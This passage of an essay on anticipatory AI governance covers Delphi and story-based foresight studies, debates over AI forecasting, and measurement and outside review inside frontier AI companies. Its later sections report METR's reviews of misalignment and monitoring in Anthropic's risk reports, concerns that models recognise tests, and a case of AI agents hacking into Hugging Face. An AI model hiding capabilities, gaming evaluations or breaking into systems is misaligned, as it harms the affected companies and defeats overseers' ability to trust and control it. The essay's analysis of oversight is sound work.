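- **Hindsight** draws on the history of similar technologies, including cases in which an industry gained control of its own regulator.
- **Insight** covers the aims and assumptions of those who govern, and in this industry also requires finding out where people are using AI.
- **Topsight** is an understanding of how AI interacts with other technologies and the rules for them.
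- **Prescience** means noticing faint signs of what may come, such as research that could soon reach a working reactor.
- **Engagement** brings in the hopes and fears of the public as well as those of experts.

A global observatory, modelled on one that other scholars proposed for genome editing, would put this into practice. It is still a proposal, so there are no results to assess. Verma and Williams themselves note that earlier attempts at anticipatory governance, on subjects such as self-driving cars and solar geoengineering, produced one-off public exercises but never a whole system.

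They also want people throughout the nuclear industry to declare when they use AI in their work, as many academic journals already require of authors. This could start without the observatory or a forecast, and a regulator could check whether it was happening. Nuclear regulators can also refuse a licence, so the declarations could affect their decisions. Few other industries that use AI have a regulator with that much power over each installation.

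### Asking experts in rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and then answer again. The aim is usually a consensus forecast, but a Policy Delphi is meant to bring out the disagreements behind a policy question. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) used a Policy Delphi to study the future of European AI governance.

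The organisers invited 203 people in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members. Most were academics, policy makers or staff of think tanks and campaigning organisations. Two people from industry took part in the first round and one in the second.

In the first round, 81% of the panel thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in regulation. Although 86% considered strong global institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% considered them likely. Members also wanted citizens' panels but did not expect them. However, they ranked citizen participation last among priorities for AI governance, so their support for it may have been weaker when they had to weigh it against other measures.

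Several questions divided them:

- About a third thought the risk-based approach of the EU's AI Act would stand the test of time, and about a quarter thought it would not. The rest were neutral.
- On whether the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, 58% were in favour and 21% against.
- Some wanted international co-operation to concentrate on the safety of the most advanced models. Others thought this too narrow and were more worried about the power of a few companies.
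- They also disagreed about whether other countries would copy the EU's rules.

The panel's most useful answers were about how to keep a law up to date. Of six possibilities, 84% of the panel rated adequate resources for enforcement as important. Regulatory sandboxes came last, with 50%, although they are among the OECD's main suggestions for agile regulation. Ojanen and colleagues conclude that a law's durability depends more on political commitment than on clever drafting. They were already worried about the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in 2025. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the package had entered into force and had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This is the kind of weakening they had in mind, although one delay does not prove the panel right.

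The percentages should be read with care because each of the 19 respondents accounts for about five points. Only one came from industry, and the 80% opposition to relying on industry to regulate itself might have been much lower if there had been more. Ojanen and colleagues also departed from the usual method by admitting new members in the second round and giving them only general findings from the first. This widened the range of opinion, but nobody systematically reconsidered their answers in light of other people's reasons. The exercise was closer to two linked surveys than to a discussion, and it could not show whether taking part changed anyone's mind.

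### Stories from readers, writers and developers

Experts can miss harms that fall on people unlike themselves. In *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) therefore asked residents of EU countries to write short stories about how generative AI might damage the news environment within five years. They recruited 52 news consumers, 52 content creators (such as journalists and copywriters) and 52 technology developers. Each writer received £11, with a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories.

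The researchers dropped 20 of the 156 stories for being off topic and another 17 for showing at least two signs of AI authorship, such as a high score from detection software or a suspiciously short writing time. That left 119 stories, from 35 news consumers, 41 content creators and 43 developers.

To analyse the stories, two of the researchers independently read the same 30, ten from each group, and labelled every harm they found. They compared their labels and agreed on a common scheme. One then coded the remaining stories, adding labels where necessary, and all three researchers revised the scheme over three long meetings. They ended up with ten themes: well-being, labour, autonomy, legal rights, media quality, security, trustworthiness, politics, social cohesion and education.

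News consumers wrote more than the other groups about personal well-being, including addiction and the distress that fake images cause, and about no longer knowing what to trust. But the harms that Kieslich and colleagues found missing from experts' earlier lists concern the working lives of people in the media, and it was content creators and developers, not news consumers, who raised them. In one story, a journalist called Alejandro has to choose between using an unreliable AI system and doing his own research, which would take longer. Experts had already predicted job losses, but the stories added the pressure on someone who knows the tool is poor and is tempted to use it anyway.

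None of the 119 stories mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which several expert reviews had included. The instructions directed the writers' attention to the news, which probably explains part of this omission. Kieslich and colleagues reasonably see their method as an addition to expert assessment.

The comparison between groups has a weakness, because participants had to invent a main character from their own group. When news consumers write about readers' feelings and developers write about hacking, the difference may come from the assignment as much as from experience. Asking some people in each group to write about a character from another group would have helped to separate the two.

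The researchers also asked whether a legal duty to label AI-generated content would prevent the harm in each story. Between 34% and 44% of each group expected it to be highly effective. Content creators were the most doubtful, with 29% expecting no effect, compared with 18% of developers and 15% of news consumers. Doubters raised practical objections that a legislator could use. Some thought that readers would stop noticing the labels, as people do with warnings on cigarette packets, and others thought that propagandists would ignore the law.

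For a second study, *My Future with My Chatbot*, Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2024) recruited 135 people in the United States and let them describe good effects as well as bad. The researchers removed off-topic stories, and 14 people withdrew when asked about suspected AI writing, which left 106 stories. The researchers developed a set of codes from the texts, as before, and then counted how many stories contained each kind of effect.

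| Effect of personal chatbots | On individuals | On society |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 47 stories (44%) | 5 stories (5%) |
| Undesirable | 40 stories (38%) | 26 stories (25%) |

People expected chatbots to help them with work, confidence or loneliness, but rarely expected society to benefit. The personal harms they described included losing the ability to think critically, becoming isolated and losing a job. For society, they wrote about mass unemployment, misinformation and dependence on a few large companies. Some worries came up only once, such as a falling birth rate or the decline of religion. A survey with fixed answers would probably have missed these, although a single mention is not evidence that the harm is likely.

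White participants described undesirable effects more often than other participants (59% against 44%). Kieslich and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the sample was small, and the difference could easily shrink or disappear in a larger study.

Both studies show that researchers can collect a wide range of concerns quickly and fairly cheaply. Neither presented the stories to a company or regulator as part of the experiment, whereas the Dutch workshops used scenarios to start discussions with people who could act on them.

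### A procedure for developers

Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025), in *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, set out to connect such foresight to action. They observe that computer scientists who write about the possible harms of their work seldom discuss how to prevent them. Their procedure, P-FAGE, has four steps:

1. **Planning.** The team decides whom to involve, where the system's boundaries lie, which outcomes to consider, which methods to use and how it will respond to what it finds.
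2. **Foresight.** It explores possible effects, using methods such as scenarios, workshops and deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave.
3. **Action and governance.** It reduces the risks it has found, brings in others where it lacks control, and prepares for harm that it failed to prevent. If the remaining risk is too high, it considers stopping.
4. **Evaluation.** It examines how well it carried out the process and whether it acted on what it learned.

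Katzman and colleagues illustrate the procedure with an imaginary chatbot for American veterans waiting to see a mental health counsellor. A team that includes transgender veterans is more likely to notice that the chatbot handles some subjects badly. If the team treats the counselling service as part of the system, it may realise that officials could cite heavy use of the chatbot as a reason to cut appointments with human counsellors. The team must also decide in advance what the chatbot should do in a crisis, such as whether to contact the police or someone the veteran has chosen.

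P-FAGE includes some of what the OECD left out, because developers do the foresight work themselves and have to change something at the end. But it comes from a review of three research fields, and the veterans' chatbot only illustrates it, so nobody yet knows whether teams that follow it build safer products.

The procedure will be hard to test. Katzman and colleagues rightly say that accuracy is the wrong measure, since a team that foresees a harm and prevents it will have made a false prediction. But a team that worries about a harm that was never going to happen will also see no harm occur. A fair trial would need to compare teams that use the procedure with similar teams that do not.

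Katzman and colleagues accept that commercial pressure may leave companies little time for the procedure. They suggest that regulators use it to decide which harms were "reasonably foreseeable", and hold developers liable if they skipped a step or did it badly. Liability would give companies a reason to take part, but it would also reward good paperwork, so regulators would have to check what the team changed as well as what it wrote down.

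### Nordmann's objection

All these exercises assume that thinking about possible futures helps people act well now. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, disputes this in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*. He agrees that people should prepare for surprises but denies that they need even tentative knowledge of the future to do so.

His argument depends on distinguishing two senses of "future". Firefighters train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant, and learner drivers for a child running into the road. These events are in the future only in a trivial sense, because they belong to the world as it is and similar things have happened before. Rising sea levels are serious, but they are also a trivial future in this sense because scientists can extend a trend they already observe. A non-trivial future is a world transformed by new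 technology, such as one in which machines can read minds.

Nordmann thinks nobody can anticipate a non-trivial future. Reaching it would take breakthroughs that have not happened, and its people would have changed along with their technology. They might not value privacy as people do today, so judging their devices by present standards would be paternalistic. He also thinks claiming to foresee such a future encourages the illusion that experts can steer history.

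Looking too far ahead can also make people miss what is already happening. Nordmann's example is fracking, the extraction of oil and gas by fracturing rock. The idea was old, but he says it surprised policy makers and technology assessors because they expected the latest science to determine the future of energy.

He still sees a place for imagining other worlds. People can treat a scenario as a proposal and ask whether they would like to live that way, without asking whether it will happen. They can also examine what promises about a technology reveal about the present, learn from history, and watch closely for consequences as they appear. He considers real-time technology assessment compatible with this approach, so he objects to one use of scenarios rather than to the whole programme.

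Nordmann and the scenario writers therefore differ little in practice, since Guston and Kieslich also deny that their scenarios are predictions. But somebody has to decide which scenarios deserve money and attention. The OECD's group could not have chosen among 38 risks by asking only which worlds people would dislike, because a terrible but nearly impossible outcome may matter less than a moderate but likely one. Nordmann allows such judgements of likelihood within the world as it is, but with AI it is hard to say which possibilities belong to that world.

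### Lazar's technological horizon

In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the philosopher Seth Lazar tries to draw that boundary. He accepts much of the case against speculation, including that forecasters have often assumed a technology's properties alone determine its effects, as when they expected the internet to trap everyone in an echo chamber. But he thinks early ethical work is worth the risk when four conditions hold: progress is rapid, discoveries could reach users quickly, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some influence over them. He argues that AI meets all four. A company can send a new model to billions of people in a software update, and its engineers can shape how the model behaves, whereas an ethicist can do little about the side effects of a drug.

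Lazar limits the work to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about present AI systems and institutions. Within it, he asks which hazards and opportunities would arise if plausible extensions of today's systems acquired certain capabilities, without trying to predict how everything will turn out.

His main example is AI agents, which carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. In 2025 he could still count a long stall in their development among the possibilities, along with agents that matched or greatly surpassed people. His analysis does not depend on which came true. If capable agents enter an economy that a few large platforms already dominate, they will tend to concentrate power further. Designers and regulators can respond to that tendency without knowing how strong it will be.

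This is a good answer to the charge of false knowledge, and it includes much of what Nordmann permits. It also weakens the charge of distraction, since a hazard that follows from existing platforms is partly a present problem. Lazar's evidence that such work succeeds is weaker. He says that biased algorithms have done less damage than people feared because researchers exposed the danger early. That may be true, but the fears may also have been exaggerated, and he offers no comparison that would distinguish the two explanations.

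### Whether the horizon moves too fast

Lazar also asks whether the method covers transformative AI, meaning AI that rapidly changes almost every part of society and has capabilities that are hard to foresee in detail. He says this depends on whether it will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and whether the rest of the world will look more or less as it does now when it arrives. He answers yes to both, and sees a real chance of transformative AI within a decade.

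Knowing how a system works does not guarantee knowing what its successors will do, so similarity between systems helps less than Lazar suggests. He thinks future systems will probably resemble current ones about as much as DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model from 2025, resembles GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two share a basic design, but someone who understood GPT-2 thoroughly could not have worked out from that design what people would be doing with R1. Lazar recalls that in 2022 many people thought real competence in language would require human-level general intelligence. A foresight horizon set then would have been badly out of date within about a year.

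The assumption of a stable world is the weaker of the two. Lazar's method works for ordinary agents because it holds the economy and the law roughly constant while varying the technology. Transformative AI would, by his own definition, change nearly everything else too. Institutions may look familiar on the day it arrives, which is enough for thinking about its first effects, but they would soon change. Earlier systems might also have greatly altered jobs, companies and governments by then. Lazar sees part of this problem and concedes that, for transformative AI, holding everything else constant would be the riskier assumption. But if he drops it, he also loses the restriction that made his forecasts credible.

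The defence therefore applies to the next systems developers are likely to build, and perhaps to the early effects of much more powerful ones. It does not justify detailed descriptions of society ten years after transformative AI. Rapid progress brings new capabilities within reach sooner, but it also makes any analysis of them go out of date faster. The European experts finished their questionnaires in mid-2024, and their results appeared in late 2025. That is a long delay for advice on a technology they expected to advance too fast for governments to keep up.

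Nordmann's position has the opposite problem. He would have assessors respond to consequences as they become discernible, which works if there is time to respond. When a new model can reach hundreds of millions of people within weeks, assessors who wait for visible effects may find themselves in the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma almost at once. Whether a capability seems too remote to anticipate, as in his example of a machine that reads minds, also depends on when it is judged. A machine that writes competent essays on any subject would have seemed just as remote in 2013.

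Lazar and Nordmann are closer in their views on the most powerful AI systems than their general positions suggest. Lazar's most cautious proposal is to examine the futures that AI companies say they want and ask whether the public should support those futures. He argues, for example, that a company aiming to build a safe superintelligence should explain how citizens would keep democratic control over it. Nordmann recommends treating technological promises in much the same way. Lazar also wants procedures that people can adapt at short notice when they know more, which is close to what Nordmann's firefighters do. Neither task requires a correct forecast, but somebody has to keep watching the systems and have the authority to act on what they see.

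## Measurement and review inside frontier AI companies

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose models, already do some of the work that Guston and Sarewitz proposed in 2002, though they seldom call it technology assessment. They track their own research progress, study how people use their products, and have begun to show internal records to outside reviewers. Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

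### Tracking research that outsiders cannot see

The Arizona centre mapped nanotechnology by counting publications and patents. This method would work poorly for frontier AI because the companies publish little about how they train their models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests of a model's abilities cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

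Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, sets out three things to measure: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI agents working on the company's systems, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

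Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so any error in rating who led a piece of work directly affects the result. The company's earlier method, asking its staff, also had limitations. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an employee survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found the sample too small and the answer options too coarse to provide much information about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

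OpenAI published a different kind of measurement in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's record of pretraining loss in a post called "Perplexity and Intelligence". Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before:

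log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum, over all N tokens, of log p(token given the tokens before it)

Perplexity is the exponential of this number, and a lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains Pachocki's proposal that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. This would be a stage gate like the one EPSRC set for the SPICE balloon, except that the companies would enforce it on themselves. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that the data would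 give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

Less than two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his own company's loss curve and said he was responding in kind. Companies rarely release such data. His release is a small example of the second step of the ladder, a changed decision, and it is well documented because Kaplan gave his reason at the time.

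### How to read the loss curve

METR's staff quickly reanalysed OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity went from falling by about 2% a year to about 14%.

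The acceleration is large, but its cause is disputed. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up, having failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the improvements accumulated in that time all at once. gw does not claim to have proved this, only that any more dramatic explanation would have to be more convincing. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

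The answer matters for forecasting because a company that has caught up may slow down again, whereas one whose AI systems are now improving their successors may not. The curve looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the researchers were doing. Finding that out is closer to the interviews and laboratory visits of the older mapping work.

Loss also doesn't measure progress from the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as solving scientific problems and receives rewards for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. On Mowshowitz's reading of the data, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4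 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models became far more capable over the same period.

Kaplan objects to a limit on loss because the measure leaves out much of what makes a model capable, companies could game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. He still calls loss an excellent research tool and wants to work on shared measures. Mowshowitz adds that loss scores from different companies are hard to compare because each company splits text into tokens differently and trains on different data.

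Even a perfect measure of capability would be only part of a research map. A loss curve shows how fast a company is progressing, but not what kinds of expertise its researchers lack or who its work will affect.

### Studies of use

The second kind of work, studying how people use AI and how it affects them, has permanent staff. When The Verge profiled Anthropic's societal impacts team in late 2025, the team had nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees. One of the team's main tools is Clio, which uses Claude to sort large numbers of conversations into topics without showing researchers individual conversations. Anthropic also has economists who publish a regular Economic Index.

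For the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's index, researchers had Claude answer a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts. These covered the user's and the model's skills, how complex the task was, how much freedom Claude had, whether it succeeded, and whether the purpose was work, study or personal. By June 2026, agents working for long periods made up so much of the use that transcripts no longer fully showed how people used Claude. For that month's edition, Anthropic (2026) therefore sampled conversations continuously and added a survey, linking about 9,700 people's answers to records of their use.

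Nearly six in ten respondents expected that AI could do a larger share of their work within a year. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs, while people who delegated the most to Claude were the most optimistic about pay and job security. Anthropic had found the same worry among early-career workers in earlier interviews with 81,000 users.

This survey is a much larger early-warning system than the Arizona centre could afford, and it improves on an opinion poll by linking what people say to what they do. But it covers only Claude's users, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than five sessions. People in computing and mathematical jobs made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American workers. A call-centre worker who lost a job to AI and never used Claude could not have been included. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general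 population.

The most useful of these studies for planning an intervention is a small randomized trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). Three Anthropic researchers asked 50 professional analysts to carry out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Some of the choices had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomized which option the agent would favour. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. With two options and no influence from the agent, they would have chosen it about half the time.

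This result complicates an earlier finding from Anthropic. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) drew on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most of the planning decisions, while Claude decided how to carry them out. Both findings can be true, because a transcript records who announces a decision and may not show who thought of it. The trial was small and used one kind of task, but random assignment makes it better evidence of influence than even a very large set of transcripts. The trial also bears on Fisher's decision protocol, which assumes that the scientist filling in the four boxes makes the choice.

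Outside researchers have had some access to the same material. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a study of roughly 250,000 Claude conversations by three independent groups, including ones at Stanford and Oxford. In more than half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks. This is more consistent with the trial than with the idea that people keep important decisions to themselves.

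OpenAI and Google DeepMind have comparable staff, though they are harder to count. In 2025, OpenAI's economists and their academic co-authors published an analysis of about 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. Staff ethicists at Google DeepMind led a long report on the ethics of AI assistants in 2024, before most people had used one that could act for them. Geoff Keeling, who helped develop Google's ethics workshops, was among its lead authors.

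This research shows more about what users do than about how the companies responded. The clearest recorded response came in 2024, when Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. Anthropic removed the accounts because the overall pattern broke its rules, even though no single conversation did. The finding led to action, but only to enforcement against users, and the model stayed the same. The companies have published far less about whether a finding on jobs or dependence ever delayed a release or altered a design.

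### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers have looked most closely at Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR first reviewed one in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), after seeing both the public and the unredacted drafts. In March 2026, it reviewed a report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 with the same access (METR, 2026).

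METR's review of the February 2026 report was the most critical. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from a model automating research and development was very low. METR agreed, based on later evidence that included its own tests, but said that the evidence in the report could not establish this conclusion and that it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

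Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) was more elaborate. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, builds its case from eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and most of the others concern how likely various kinds of misalignment are and whether safeguards would limit the harm. The section lists its own weak points, such as the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the argument.

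Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case for low risk on behalf of METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to safeguards or to training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

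The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a strong argument for inside access, because even a careful reader of the public report would have judged the monitoring too favourably and had no way to know it.

The reviewers could not establish whether the models were misaligned, because they ran no tests of their own for the review and largely had to trust the company's account of its evidence. If the risk was low because the models lacked certain abilities, the reviewers' reassurance will also weaken with each more capable model, and the argument for low risk will have to rely more on safeguards.

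METR examined Anthropic more deeply in their second round. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like an employee's. On 5 November, METR published two documents based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic writes these thresholds itself, and its August report records a revision to this one.

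| Subject of the review | What METR saw | Its conclusion | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report | The report and some private material | Risk very low | Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show it |
| Misalignment, August report | The internal report only | Risk probably low | The methods might miss a higher risk |
| Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Risk low | The models may have passed an early warning threshold |

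The companion document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

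The consequences became clear within a month. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR estimated that AI itself accounted for 80% of the past year's acceleration. Tadepalli argues for less than 50%. He uses a simple model in which software progress depends on research labour, by people or AI, and on the computing power available for experiments:

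progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubled effective labour and nothing else changed, progress would speed up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. But a company whose researchers have twice as many ideas to test also has a strong incentive to buy more computing power. If computing power doubled too, progress would double, and much of the gain would come from the added compute. Tadepalli concludes that rules restricting research compute would be more effective than METR's figure implies.

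This disagreement is partly about definitions, because AI could fairly be credited with compute that a company bought only because AI made it worth buying. The rest is a factual disagreement about how quickly Anthropic's research compute grew and how the company used it. Outsiders have to rely on a model with assumed exponents, and the people who have seen the records cannot describe them in full.

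### What the reviews changed

The reviews have had some effect on what Anthropic publishes. After criticizing the February report, METR wrote a second version of its review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR had also recommended that the company report other evidence, including early signs of acceleration, and in September Anthropic began publishing estimates of how much research Claude was leading. The timing suggests that the recommendation had some influence, but public pressure over the pace of AI may have mattered more.

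Changing a report does not change the model it describes. The August report dealt with models as they stood in mid-July, and METR's reviews appeared on 20 October and 5 November, too late to influence whether Anthropic built those models or began to use them. Three or four months is a long delay in a field where loss had started to fall seven times faster. The SPICE panel, by contrast, met while its balloon was still on the ground, and the funder had promised to wait for the panel's answer. METR's reviews are soft interventions, since the company can continue as before even if a review is damning.

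One argument for reviewing afterwards is that a company may reason more carefully if it knows outsiders will examine its reasoning. Another is that the next report can benefit from criticism of the last. METR's reviews since 2025 fit this pattern to some degree, as its access has grown and Anthropic's arguments have become more detailed. But the reviewers of the August report were still not satisfied, and nobody has shown that the reviews made Anthropic's models safer.

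### Who employs the assessors

The researchers who wrote the usage studies work for the companies whose products they study. An employer can affect such research without censoring anyone, because it chooses the questions, the staff and the publication date.

In December 2025 WIRED reported that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in recent months. Four people familiar with the matter told the magazine that the company had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote in a farewell message that the team felt a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company. OpenAI replied that it had widened the team's work since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team did rigorous research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that a company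 putting AI into the world should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects.

These accounts are somewhat compatible, since a company can publish plenty of good economics while preferring topics that come with a solution. The report relies partly on unnamed sources, and nobody outside OpenAI can compare what the team published with what it proposed. Cunningham, who left OpenAI over publishing, later joined METR, where he is free to write about his former employer. He contributed to METR's analysis of OpenAI's loss data, though he is hardly neutral.

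Anthropic's trial with the 50 analysts shows that in-house researchers can publish awkward results, but readers cannot tell how many others were never published. Companies could make this easier to check by announcing studies before they have the results, as medical researchers do with clinical trials.

METR is more independent, but not fully. Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to have no equity in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. METR states on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations and research. Free use of the products is a smaller conflict of interest than a salary, but a company could make METR's work much harder by withdrawing that access.

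An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows this dependence in practice. A large group of AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and METR studied what the agents had done. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR's small team could not read them all, so it gave much of the analysis to AI, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in usage. It had to keep asking OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text the models could process, which eventually rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR acknowledged in its report that its AI assistants were often unreliable. The investigators therefore depended on the company they were investigating to work quickly, and on AI for accurate findings about the agents.

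The rules on publication have improved. For the October review of misalignment, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole document or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR says that the company's feedback did not change its conclusions. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact private information, but METR could disclose that it had been redacted and say whether the findings depended on it. However, in its updated review of the February report, METR noted that the report relied substantially on private evidence and said it had not considered whether omitting that evidence was appropriate.

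METR specialises in what models can do and whether developers could lose control of them, so it does not cover everything. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says that companies which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators. Unlike STIR and the Munich robotics project, none of these arrangements places a historian, a sociologist or a nurse among the engineers. Like Fisher's embedded researchers, METR's team has inside access, but it uses that access to judge the company rather than to help scientists think through a choice.

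### Where the public comes in

Of the four components of real-time technology assessment, research mapping is now well developed inside these companies, at least for speed and capability. Early warning is strong for customers but weak for everyone else. Case studies of earlier technologies play only a small part in the measurements and risk reports.

The fourth component, in which researchers and lay people discuss possible effects and develop alternatives, is the least developed, but companies have tried something similar. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the written principles for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000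 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their answers with its own rules, and changed some of the rules where the two differed.

In both exercises, unlike in the American citizens' forum of 2008, somebody with power over the technology had an interest in the answers and acted on some of them. That puts both at the second step, and the Claude 3 principle arguably at the third. But the discussion was much less thorough than in the forum, whose panels spent a month questioning experts and one another. Most participants in these exercises voted on short statements or rated answers, and had little chance to hear why an engineer might disagree.

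The subject was also narrow. Participants could say how a chatbot should talk about a sensitive topic, but the companies did not ask them how much research AI should lead, how fast the models should improve or what evidence of safety should come first. Pachocki and Kaplan were discussing these questions in late 2026, and most of those who replied publicly were other AI researchers and commentators.

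## Adapting the methods to a frontier AI project

Assessors have had their best results in settings unlike a frontier AI company. The laboratories in STIR let doctoral students watch the work and write about it, EPSRC could withhold funding for the SPICE balloon, and the Munich team had four years to assess one robot. A company such as Anthropic or OpenAI guards its research, raises its own capital, releases new models every few months and sells them for almost any purpose.

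### Getting in, and getting the findings out

Access has become easier for outside assessors. By October 2026, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that such access allows deeper and more flexible assessment while keeping sensitive material under stronger security controls.

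Publishing the findings is still hard. Anthropic says it withholds some information because it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. A social scientist would run into the second reason constantly. Fisher could describe how an engineer replaced a "messy" material, but a similar story from a frontier company might reveal a training technique that competitors could copy. METR had the same problem with its November assessment.

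An embedded researcher could therefore help a team without outsiders ever finding out. To address this, the researcher and the company could agree at the start to share facts that reveal little about the technology, such as how many decisions the researcher discussed with the team, how many of those decisions changed, and whether the changes concerned cost, safety or people outside the company.

### Private money

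No research council could have the leverage over Anthropic that EPSRC has over the projects it funds. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it floated on the stock market in November 2026, the largest flotation on record according to the Associated Press.

Spending on this scale also makes it harder to change course. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports enormous infrastructure commitments in the documents Anthropic filed before its flotation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) warns that AI infrastructure may become difficult to reverse once the investments, technical standards and working routines around it are established. Even if it is too late to influence the next data centre, a company can still choose what to train there.

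Inside a company, the nearest equivalent to a grant is an allocation of computing power. Every large training run needs one, so whoever allocates it could attach conditions. But executives who set a condition can also drop it. A regulator that could refuse a licence would have firmer leverage, and an insurer or a large government customer might too.

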